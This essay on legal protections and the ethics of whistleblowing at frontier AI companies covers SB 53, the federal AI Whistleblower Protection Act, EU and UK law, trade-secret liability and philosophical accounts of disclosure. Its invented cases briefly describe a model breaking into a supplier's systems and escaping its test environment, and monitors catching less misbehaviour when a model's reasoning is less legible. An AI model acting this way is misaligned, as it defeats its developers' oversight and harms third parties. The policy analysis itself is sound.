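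Most of these complaints never became famous, so selective memory affects the result much less. But the employees may have complained when their companies were behaving unusually badly, and some of those companies would have improved anyway. Accounts and tax payments are also easier to measure than how carefully a company tests its AI models.

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied records of more than a million internal reports, obtained from a firm that runs hotlines for US companies. Companies whose staff used the hotlines more had fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. In a 2018 summary for Harvard Business Review, Stubben and Welch wrote that a one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years.

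A high number of reports may therefore be a good sign, because it suggests that staff trust the hotline and managers hear about problems early. The reports may not have prevented the lawsuits, since well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. Still, the evidence suggests that an AI company with almost no internal reports shouldn't assume all is well.

In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos studied payments to whistleblowers under the US False Claims Act. The act lets someone who exposes fraud against the government sue on its behalf and usually receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The researchers used court rulings that made such lawsuits more rewarding in some parts of the country than in others. Where the incentives grew, people filed more lawsuits, the Justice Department investigated for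 longer and joined a larger share of the cases, and more of them ended in a settlement.

If the reward money had mainly attracted false accusations, the government would probably have joined a smaller share of the cases. This makes rewards look promising, but they work most easily when a court can recover money from a proven fraud. A researcher's warning that a model is becoming harder to monitor may prevent a disaster without producing any money for a court to share with the researcher.

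### Wiblin's case for permanent pressure

Wiblin argues that society needs a lasting way to hold AI companies to account, through employees who object, journalists who investigate, and experts and advocates who explain what the companies are doing wrong. He thinks governments will often be too slow. Pressure can work faster, he says, because many people inside the companies want to do the right thing, and executives fear losing staff who decide they work for "the bad guys". He calls the record of such efforts "pretty remarkable" given how little work has gone into them.

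That record probably looks better than it is, because failures are harder to find. Outside pressure may also get credit for changes that had other causes. People close to the companies told Curi that executives adapted partly because AI had become politically unpopular and safety incidents had drawn more scrutiny. Still, the speed of the response on the exit terms and the draft bill is hard to explain without public pressure.

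A more serious problem is that this kind of pressure works best on companies that already care what safety researchers think. Anthropic answered its critics within two days, partly because many of its employees share their concerns. A company whose staff and customers don't care could ignore the same campaign. Campaigners may therefore spend most of their effort on the more responsive companies, where they are more likely to win, and give the others a reason to hire fewer people who worry about safety. Policymakers also told Curi they were frustrated with AI companies for opposing some proposals and supporting others, and one source said researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington.

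Wiblin could reply that campaigners can pursue both public pressure and legislation, and that a campaign can at least stop a company from weakening a bill. The Anthropic case partly supports him. But only a law would bind a company that doesn't mind criticism, so campaigners probably achieve the most when they use a disclosure to get a rule that applies to every company.

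## What the law protects and what it punishes

Public pressure may change a company's policy, but an employee needs a law to make the company rehire her. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to retaliate against workers for making a "protected disclosure", but they limit which workers are covered, what information they can disclose and who can receive it. If an employee tells the same facts to someone the law doesn't name, her employer may be free to dismiss and sue her.

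### Two California laws

Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California, where section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects whistleblowers. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on the state's AI policy report, the section covers public and private employees who report a breach of any federal, state or local law to a government agency or inside the company. It also bars employers from adopting policies that prevent such reports.

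The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that someone broke the law, so she can be wrong and still be protected. But she needs to point to a law, and a reckless test schedule may not break one. The section also lets employers act against staff who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets, which gives an AI company an obvious argument in court.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has filled part of this gap since January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. At those companies it protects a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities clearly qualifies. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may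 not, and a recruiter doesn't. The text doesn't mention former employees. An earlier version also protected contractors, but an amendment removed them, according to the Legislature's analysis of the bill.

The danger has to be very large. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that does one of the following:

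- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A whistleblower doesn't have to wait for the catastrophe or prove that it would have happened. But a danger to 40 people is too small to qualify, and a warning that models' reasoning is gradually becoming harder to read may not be specific enough.

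SB 53 also protects reports that a company has broken the law's transparency rules, and this protection may prove more useful in practice. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and summarise the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Breaking some safety promises is therefore now illegal, and an employee who reports a violation doesn't have to argue that 50 people might die. Staff outside the narrow group of covered employees can report these violations too, because SB 53 preserves their rights under section 1102.5. If an OpenAI employee had shared The Midas Project's belief that the release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke the company's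 own framework, she could have reported it under that section.

### Whom staff may tell, and what they can win

Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists, private evaluators or the public. It also omits California's Office of Emergency Services, although companies must report critical safety incidents to that office and any member of the public may do so. An employee who reported a violation of law to the office could still rely on section 1102.5, because the office is a government agency. Her position would be less clear if she reported only a danger.

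Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must update the reporter monthly on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in the report. This should make it harder for a compliance team to close a complaint without the board's knowledge. Companies must also tell covered employees about their rights, either through a notice at work or in writing every year.

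An employee who sues under SB 53 has to show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This eases the problem of proving motive, because the company has the records of how it treated other people. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and that order stays in force during an appeal. In considering such relief, the court must take into account whether the company's conduct would frighten other staff. If the employee wins, the court may make the company pay her lawyers.

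The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the transparency rules. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine, and the whistleblower gets no share of it or any other reward for reporting.

In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomed the secure channel and the duty to inform staff but found the protections inadequate. Courts have not yet settled the most important terms, including who counts as a covered employee and how specific a danger must be. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the reports the office has reviewed, which should at least show whether anyone uses this route.

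### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private-sector employees. Congress has passed separate protections for reporting particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and most warnings about AI fit none of them. According to the Institute for Law and AI, the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements helped convince lawmakers that AI workers needed their own law.

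Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792) in May 2025. The bill had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a companion bill, H.R.3460, in the House. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill would protect people's reports of security vulnerabilities and AI violations. A security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone, such as a foreign entity, steal or acquire AI technology. An AI violation is a breach of federal law on AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about OpenAI's security would probably have counted as a report of a security vulnerability.

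The bill sets no minimum number of deaths. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that federal law protecting government employees has used the phrase "substantial and specific" danger for decades, and that courts haven't read it as requiring a catastrophe. The paper uses the Hugging Face attack as an example. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who foresaw that attack and warned a government body. Under the bill she would have had a good claim if the company had also failed to respond properly, but she might not have had one if it was already handling the danger well.

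Under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, staff could report to a supervisor with authority to act, a regulator or Congress. An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. After 180 days, she could take the case to a federal court and a jury. Employers could not use a contract signed in advance to force the dispute into private arbitration.

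Summaries of the bill differ on the filing deadline and contractor coverage. Legal 500 says whistleblowers have six years to file a claim, while the National Whistleblower Center says they have at least three years, and longer in some circumstances. An existing securities law uses both periods, six years from the retaliation or three from when the employee learned the relevant facts, so the two summaries may describe the same kind of clause. Legal 500 also says the bill protects independent contractors, whereas Sayidali and colleagues present contractor coverage as an improvement in a later version.

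### Gaps, objections and a failed shortcut

The bill's supporters have published its weaknesses. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) calls for Congress to pass it, ideally in a stronger form. Sayidali and colleagues, who include AIWI's co-founder Karl Koch, name three gaps in it.

The bill would make a non-disclosure agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower, but only after she has spoken, and it wouldn't punish the company for writing the agreement. Advocates of a ban on the agreement itself, like the securities regulator's Rule 21F-17, cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office. It found that sweeping agreements discourage reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. SB 53 already partly does this by forbidding a company to enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected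 report.

A ban on retaliation by employers would also not protect unpaid outside testers, because the company doesn't employ them. These academics and volunteers look for dangerous behaviour in the company's models, but the company can suspend their accounts when they find something inconvenient.

The remaining gap concerns equity. A court might decide that cancelling someone's vested shares counts as retaliation, or it might treat the value of shares in a private company as too speculative. Sayidali and colleagues propose a single sentence stating that such a clawback is unlawful. The sentence would also need to cover exclusion from share sales. This gap seems the easiest of the three to fix, and it may matter most to staff at private companies.

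Public objections to the bill are scarce. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said on Lawfare's podcast episode *A Right to Warn* that he couldn't see a downside and that at most "it doesn't go far enough". OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* warns that any such law has to balance disclosure against companies' legitimate interest in their trade secrets, but concludes that this bill does so and prefers it to SB 53. An employer could argue that "failure to appropriately respond" is vague, and that an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could quickly file a safety complaint. The bill would protect her only if her belief was reasonable, which a judge or jury would decide, perhaps years later.

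Procedure has been the bigger obstacle. Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, but his bill went to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, then led by Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, describes a letter in which 22 groups urged Cassidy to support the bill. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, wrote in *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* that budget negotiations could sidetrack the bill despite support from both parties.

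In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can stop by objecting. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) explains the procedure in an account of other bills that failed this way. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Grassley's may have been one of them. His bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500.

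If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the defence bill in late November, but the proposed chip export rules had attracted far more attention than these protections.

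### New York, Illinois and the risk of a federal override

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, protects private-sector staff who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law is broken. It also covers former employees and many independent contractors. They may report to a supervisor or a public body, but must usually make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body, except when, for example, the employee reasonably fears that managers would destroy evidence. The state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. It seems to have no whistleblower section of its own, but staff will be able to report violations of its safety duties under section 740.

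Illinois now has protection similar to that of New York, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as the exception among the states. Since January 2025 the Illinois Whistleblower Act has covered an employee who believes in good faith that her employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. She may tell a government agency, a supervisor, a principal officer or a board member. An AI researcher in Chicago may therefore have broader protection for an ordinary safety warning than one in San Francisco.

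Congress could weaken some of these protections while writing other AI rules. In June 2026 Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that the draft included whistleblower protections but would also have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies develop models. States could keep laws of "general applicability", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The general whistleblower laws of California, New York and Illinois should fall under that exception, because they cover all kinds of employers. SB 53's whistleblower chapter applies only to frontier developers, so a company could argue that it regulates model development, while an employee could answer that it regulates how companies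 treat their staff.

The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills, including the FRONTIER Act, which covers catastrophic risk. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the original version of that act would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Even if SB 53's whistleblower chapter survived, staff could not report violations of state transparency rules that no longer applied, but they could report violations of the federal rules that replaced them, because section 1102.5 also covers federal law.

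By the end of November, Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's revision, which would leave stricter state laws in place. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him.

Federal pressure can also stop a state law before it passes. A Utah bill would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue and set safety and child-protection rules for developers. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. That objection was to the whole bill, so it doesn't show that the administration opposes whistleblower protection in particular.

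### When Europeans may go public

Unlike these American laws, the European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 sets out when a person may tell the press. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, provided they have reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true. They can report inside the company first or go straight to a public authority, which must normally respond within three months, or six in justified cases.

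A person who goes public has protection in any of these situations:

- She has already reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation, or would probably achieve little because, for example, someone might destroy the evidence or the authority might be colluding with the company.

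If she meets these conditions and reasonably believes the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach, the company can't hold her liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret. If it dismisses her, it has to prove it had another reason. She remains liable if she committed a separate crime, such as hacking, to get the information.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has extended the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the act. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents, so an employee in Paris who sees her company hide such an incident can now report it under the Directive. The Directive still doesn't cover dangers that break no EU law, and member states apply it through their own laws, which differ.

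The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. Insiders can write in any official EU language, stay anonymous and receive encrypted replies. An employee in California could use it, but she would be taking a legal risk. The AI Office isn't a federal authority, so SB 53 doesn't name it as a recipient, and she may find it hard to enforce a European right if she is dismissed in San Francisco.

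In the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who reasonably believe that their report is in the public interest and shows, among other things, a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to someone's health or safety. They can tell their employer or a regulator on an official list. They can go to the press only under stricter conditions, including that they do not act for personal gain and that going public is reasonable in the circumstances. A contract term is void insofar as it tries to prevent a protected disclosure. The law's main weakness for AI staff is that Britain has no regulator for frontier AI, so it may be unclear which official body should receive a warning about a model.

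### What a company or prosecutor can do

Breach of contract is the simplest claim for a company to bring. If an employee promised to keep information confidential and then gave it to a reporter, the company can ask a court for damages or for an order that forbids further disclosure. A court may refuse to enforce a contract that hides a violation of law, but the employee may have to pay for months of litigation before the court decides.

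A trade secret claim can cost a leaker far more. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company can sue someone who discloses a secret she had a duty to protect. It can recover its losses, and if she acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can add up to twice that amount. If the disclosure costs the company $10 million, the award could reach $30 million. The company first has to show that the information is a trade secret. A training technique probably qualifies, but a failed safety test is a harder case because keeping it secret may mainly spare the company embarrassment.

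The same act gives whistleblowers immunity, in 18 USC 1833(b). Nobody is liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A person may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. Companies have to mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors, or they can't recover the extra damages or legal fees from anyone they didn't notify.

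But the immunity is a defence, and a whistleblower may have to prove it applies. In *Unum Group v. Loftus*, a 2016 case in Massachusetts, an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. He asked the court to dismiss the trade secret claim, citing the immunity, but the judge refused because nobody had yet established what the documents contained or how he planned to use them. The immunity also doesn't excuse breaking into a system to get the information.

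The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only reports of suspected violations of law, while SB 53 also protects warnings about catastrophic dangers that may be legal. An employee who had to reveal a secret method to warn the attorney general of such a danger would be protected from retaliation under state law but would have no clear immunity under federal law. She could argue that a trade secret lawsuit against her is itself retaliation, but no court is known to have decided this.

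Criminal theft requires more than an unauthorised disclosure. To convict someone of stealing a trade secret under federal law, prosecutors must prove that the person intended to benefit someone other than its owner economically, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. The maximum sentence is 10 years in prison, or 15 for economic espionage, in which the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents.

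In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. According to the Justice Department, he took thousands of pages about Google's AI supercomputers while secretly working with technology companies in China, one of which he had founded. He warned nobody about a danger and stood to profit from the secrets. An employee who copies one confidential page about a hidden safety test and gives it to a regulator is in a very different position. Her good motives would help her less if she also took a valuable method unrelated to her warning.

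### One researcher and four recipients

Suppose a researcher at a large frontier developer in California tests its models for the ability to carry out cyberattacks. One model does so well that she believes an attack by it could cause billions of dollars in damage. The company releases the model anyway and leaves the result out of its public safety report. She learned of the result through her job, and her contract requires confidentiality.

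She is a covered employee who can plausibly report both a catastrophic danger and a violation of the transparency rules. She tells the board, then the state attorney general, then an outside evaluator and finally a reporter.

| Recipient | Protected | Not protected | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board | A report based on reasonable cause, made openly or through the anonymous channel | Opening files she had no right to see | Whether a private message to one director counts |
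| The attorney general | The same report, and any trade secrets she needs to disclose in confidence to report a suspected violation | Secrets unrelated to the report | Trade secret immunity if the danger broke no law |
| A private evaluator, such as METR | Nothing under SB 53 or section 1102.5, though the company may have authorised some sharing | Anything beyond what the company authorised | Whether the evaluator could count as an indirect route to a government official |
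| A reporter | Nothing under SB 53 or section 1102.5 | The disclosure itself, which may breach her contract | Whether the test result is a trade secret, and whether a court would enforce a contract that hid a violation |

The board has the final say over the company's managers, so a court would probably treat it as having authority over her. The company would probably argue that it was allowed to leave the result out. SB 53 lets companies remove information from public reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but they must describe and justify what they removed as far as those concerns permit. If the report has no such note, her suspicion looks much more reasonable.

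California's attorney general is the safest outside recipient for an employee's report. SB 53 names the office, the employee can use its whistleblower hotline, and the report is exempt from the state's public records law. The office may pass the report to other officials, but it must first consider the risk to trade secrets and security.

If she gives the test result to the evaluator, her protection depends mostly on who runs it. METR is private, so she can rely only on the permission the company gave her, and OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 show how badly a company and its staff can disagree about the limits of that permission. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which also evaluates AI systems, is part of the US Commerce Department, so giving it the same result would count as telling a federal authority, which SB 53 protects.

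Going to a reporter can do the most to inform the public but gives an employee the least legal protection. California's shield law helps journalists keep a source's name secret, but it doesn't stop an employer that identifies the source from firing her. The state also lets people ask a court to throw out weak lawsuits over speech on public issues, although a company's lawsuit may survive if it has a clear confidentiality agreement. Federal labour law can protect employees who speak to the press together about their own working conditions, but a danger to the public from a released model probably doesn't count as one.

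The order in which she speaks also matters. If the company dismisses her after she has told only the board and the attorney general, it has to explain why, and it can't cite a leak. Once she has told the reporter, it can give that as its reason. Her earlier reports remain protected, and the company still has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her without them. It could do this fairly easily if it had previously fired people who leaked to the press but had never reported a safety problem.

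## When an unauthorised disclosure is morally justified

A researcher in California who gives a reporter a concealed test result has very little legal protection, but she isn't necessarily acting wrongly. The law can protect someone who reports a real danger out of spite while leaving people who do the right thing unprotected. Philosophers have mostly discussed whistleblowers at carmakers, tobacco companies and spy agencies, where the harm was usually easy to describe, but many AI insiders worry about accidents that nobody has seen yet.

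### How far a promise of secrecy goes

An employee who signs a confidentiality agreement makes a promise, and her colleagues rely on it when they speak freely in meetings. But the people a dangerous model could hurt never agreed to it, and they don't know what the company knows.

CFA Institute's *The Responsibility to Lie and the Obligation to Report* (2013) describes whistleblowing as a conflict between two binding duties, where keeping one means breaking the other. One of its examples is Jeffrey Wigand, a former researcher at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, who revealed that the industry had covered up research on the harms of smoking. On this view, even a whistleblower who chooses correctly does some wrong, and she should limit it, for instance by not naming colleagues who weren't involved. Philosophers call such an act "pro tanto" wrong, meaning that there is a real reason against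 it, which stronger reasons can outweigh. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, writes that going public raises more ethical questions than reporting inside the organisation or to the authorities.

Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, considers it implausible that a freely made promise binds us whatever we promised to do. AI employees also usually promise confidentiality on their first day, before they know what they will have to hide. They can foresee having to keep quiet about unreleased products, but can hardly foresee that managers will conceal an attack by one of the company's models. Delmas adds that, on most accounts of professional ethics, a job can create a duty of confidentiality without any promise, as long as the institution has some value. AI companies make products that help many people, so one reckless launch doesn't entitle their staff to publish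 everything.

Employees may also have promised to serve a purpose larger than the company. Delmas points out that Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about surveillance by the US National Security Agency, had sworn to defend the Constitution rather than to keep secrets. OpenAI's charter states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". An employee could cite that sentence to defend a disclosure, but managers could also cite it to justify keeping a valuable method from less careful rivals.

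### Loyalty, accusation and motive

The philosopher Sissela Bok argued that a whistleblower at once dissents from a decision, breaches loyalty to her colleagues and accuses somebody. As a dissenter, she has to get the facts right and ask whether the public would benefit from knowing them. Because she is breaching loyalty, she should first look for a remedy that doesn't require this. The people she accuses deserve a fair chance to answer, which is easier if they know who is accusing them and what she saw.

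Ronald Duska, a business ethicist, objected that nobody owes a company loyalty, because a company exists to make money and has no loyalty to give in return. This is a good reply to an executive who demands silence for the company's sake, but a weaker one to Bok's concern for colleagues, who are people and may have trusted the whistleblower with their own doubts.

Bok's preference for open accusation is harder to defend when the accuser could lose most of her savings. Kumar and Santoro argue in *A Justification of Whistleblowing* that an anonymous disclosure is better than silence if it serves the public interest and has proper evidence behind it, and if the law would not protect a named discloser. An anonymous whistleblower can still be fair to the accused by relying on documents. An executive can answer a dated email without knowing who released it, but he can't do much to answer an unnamed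 person's claim that he "doesn't care about safety".

Kumar and Santoro also propose a test of intent, which doesn't require pure motives. A disclosure passes if the discloser expects to risk more personal harm than she stands to gain. But if two engineers release the same evidence, the one who lives where the law protects and rewards whistleblowers may fail the test just because she risks less and stands to gain more. Kumar and Santoro accept that the test can't justify a disclosure by itself. It seems more useful for deciding how far to trust the discloser than whether the public should have the information.

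### De George and the prevention of harm

Richard De George wrote the best-known conditions for going public. He had in mind engineers at large companies, and particularly the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces his wording. De George permits employees to go public about a product's safety if:

- the harm that the product will do is "serious and considerable"
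- they have told their superiors
- their immediate superiors haven't satisfied them, and they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.

He says they have a duty to go public only if two more conditions hold:

- they have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company is wrong
- there is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

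De George sets stricter conditions for a duty to disclose than for permission to disclose, which makes sense because going public can end a career. But the harm may happen before an employee can exhaust every internal channel. A softer version, which the Dutch university TU Delft teaches to engineers, requires her to try only as many internal procedures as are reasonable given the danger to others and her own safety. This version suits AI companies better, since a risky training run may begin before the board next meets.

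Past cases support both the original rule and the exception. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the US Public Health Service, filed two official protests about the Tuskegee syphilis experiment before he leaked information to a newspaper, and nobody sued him for it. Four NSA whistleblowers before Snowden used only lawful internal routes. According to Delmas, the FBI harassed them, and the Justice Department prosecuted one, Thomas Drake. An employee who has watched this happen to colleagues has a fair reason to skip an internal channel.

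Michael Davis, another philosopher, thought that theories like De George's fit real whistleblowers badly. In his view, they treat disclosure as help that a decent person can give without much sacrifice, but many whistleblowers suffer badly for it. The theories also require a serious harm that disclosure is expected to prevent, but some whistleblowers expose deceit that injures nobody, and disclosure often comes too late to prevent harm. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the rocket manufacturer Morton Thiokol, argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, but he is famous as a whistleblower mainly for his testimony to the presidential commission after the explosion had killed seven astronauts.

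Defenders of De George reply that Davis misread such cases. Boisjoly's testimony couldn't save the Challenger crew, but it could help to prevent another accident, and fraud can be a serious harm if "harm" includes losing one's savings. These replies mostly leave open how an insider could meet De George's requirement of strong evidence that publicity will work. Insiders can rarely have such evidence, so very few people would ever have a duty to go public under his rules.

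### Complicity and the duties of a job

Davis based the duty on the employee's own part in the wrong. Roughly, she has to speak if she works voluntarily for a legitimate organisation, learns through her work that it is doing something seriously wrong, and has good reason to believe that her work will contribute to the wrong if she stays silent. The duty applies only if she is right about both the wrong and her contribution to it. Davis's account explains Boisjoly's testimony better, because his silence would have helped his employer give investigators a misleading account of events. It would also apply to an AI researcher who writes a safety report and then sees managers delete a failed test from it, since readers would trust the report partly because of her work.

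A recruiter who comes across the same failed test has no duty under Davis's theory, even if a phone call from her could save lives. This looks like a serious gap, but Davis can reply that complicity is one of several sources of duty, and that the recruiter has the ordinary duty to help people in danger when she easily can.

According to CIO Wiki, an online reference site, Davis's account holds that a person can't blow the whistle on a company after leaving it. This limit is harder to defend. Christopher Wylie had already left Cambridge Analytica when he revealed that the firm had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles to target people with political advertisements. He said the idea had been his. Katyal calls him one of the first technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking a non-disclosure agreement. It would be strange to say his responsibility ended when he left. AI researchers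 are in a similar position, because a model they trained can stay in use for years after they resign.

Michele Bocchiola and Emanuela Ceva base the duty to blow the whistle on a person's role in an organisation, whether or not that person contributed to the wrong. In *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within* (2021), they argue that whistleblowing can be an ordinary practice by which the members of an institution examine and correct what it does, rather than one person's desperate last resort. At an AI company, reporting a suppressed test result would then be as much a part of the job as running the test, and the company would have to provide a safe way to report it.

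*Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* objects to a related theory by Ceva and Maria Paola Ferretti. It argues that disclosure should remain a last resort, and that people in a hierarchy differ in how much power they have to stop a wrong. Ceva and Bocchiola could accept the point about power by giving the head of safety testing a heavier duty than a contractor who labels data. The last-resort objection matters less if the ordinary practice consists mainly of internal reports, since an employee could then have a routine duty to tell the board and still need a special reason to tell a newspaper.

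What a whistleblower stands to lose also limits her duty to speak. According to *Why Would I Be a Whistleblower?* (2020), a review of Ceva and Bocchiola's book on the subject, there are strong moral reasons to speak, but doing so typically requires a significant sacrifice. Boot raises the possibility that whistleblowing is therefore "supererogatory", meaning good but not morally required. This seems right for someone who would lose most of her family's wealth by going to the press, but it is a poor excuse for a manager who could safely pass on a warning and doesn't.

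### How much evidence is enough

None of these accounts requires the company to have broken a law, so an AI insider can have a moral case where she has no legal one. Evidence is a bigger problem. De George requires documents only for a duty to speak, so an insider with weaker evidence may still have permission. But he writes about harm that a product "will" do, and a later wording, in The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing*, requires the documents to show a "serious and likely danger". These wordings may not cover some of the most worrying AI accidents, which are unlikely but would be enormous.

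A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *H* the harm that a warning would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm that a false alarm would do, for example to an innocent manager's reputation. If these are the only things that count, going public does more good than harm when:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If the prevented harm is 19 times as bad as the false alarm, the insider should speak when *p* is above 5%. An impartial observer would probably want *p* to be well above 50% before agreeing that the danger was real. Read this way, De George's standard would release the insider from any duty to speak in many cases where speaking would be worthwhile.

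However, the calculation assumes that the warning is certain to prevent the harm. If the chance is only 10%, the threshold rises from 5% to about 34%. De George was therefore right to ask whether publicity would help, but his requirement of "strong evidence" treats a matter of degree as a yes-or-no test.

The formula also becomes dangerous when *H* is huge. Someone who believes humanity's survival is at stake could use it to justify leaking almost anything on a slight suspicion. Kumar and Santoro set conditions that can prevent this. A discloser may not release anything she knows to be false or lacks adequate evidence for, and her documents should be able to pass a fact-check.

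De George's demand for documents is reasonable if they only have to prove that there is a risk, not that a catastrophe would happen. Suppose a model got out of its test environment in three of 60 runs. A whistleblower can use logs to prove this to an impartial observer, even though nobody can prove that the model would cause a disaster after release. She can give anything she can't document, such as her guess about the consequences, as her opinion.

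When experts disagree, it is harder to imagine what an impartial observer would think, because two reasonable specialists could read the same logs and reach opposite conclusions. This weakens an insider's case that the company is wrong. But if the company tells the public the question is settled, she has a good case for revealing that its own experts disagree.

### Three invented cases

In each of these cases, the employee has warned her managers and the board, who decided to say nothing publicly. She is now considering an unauthorised disclosure.

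**The hidden incident.** During a test, a model breaks into the computers of a company that supplies software to hospitals and copies some files. The AI company fixes its test environment but tells neither the supplier nor any official. The engineer who maintains the environment has logs of the break-in.

**The broken commitment.** A company has promised that outside testers will examine every major model for a month before release. It gives them four days with its newest model, which seems safe, then announces that they have completed their usual review. After the announcement is published, the employee who drafted it learns that the review was cut short.

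A new training method makes a model more capable, but the model puts less of its reasoning into words. A researcher plants misbehaviour in the model's work and finds that monitors now catch 60% of it, down from 90%. Her colleagues disagree about how much this matters, and the company has made no public claim about it.

The verdicts in the table come from applying the philosophers' accounts to cases they didn't discuss. Delmas wrote about governments, so the last row adapts her conditions to a company.

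| Account | Hidden incident | Broken commitment | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| De George | Permitted, and probably a duty if the supplier is still at risk | Not permitted unless the short test leaves a serious danger | Doubtful, because the harm is indirect and experts disagree |
| Davis | A duty if her silence helps to hide the break-in | A duty if the deception is serious, because she wrote the announcement | Probably no duty, because an honest disagreement isn't wrongdoing |
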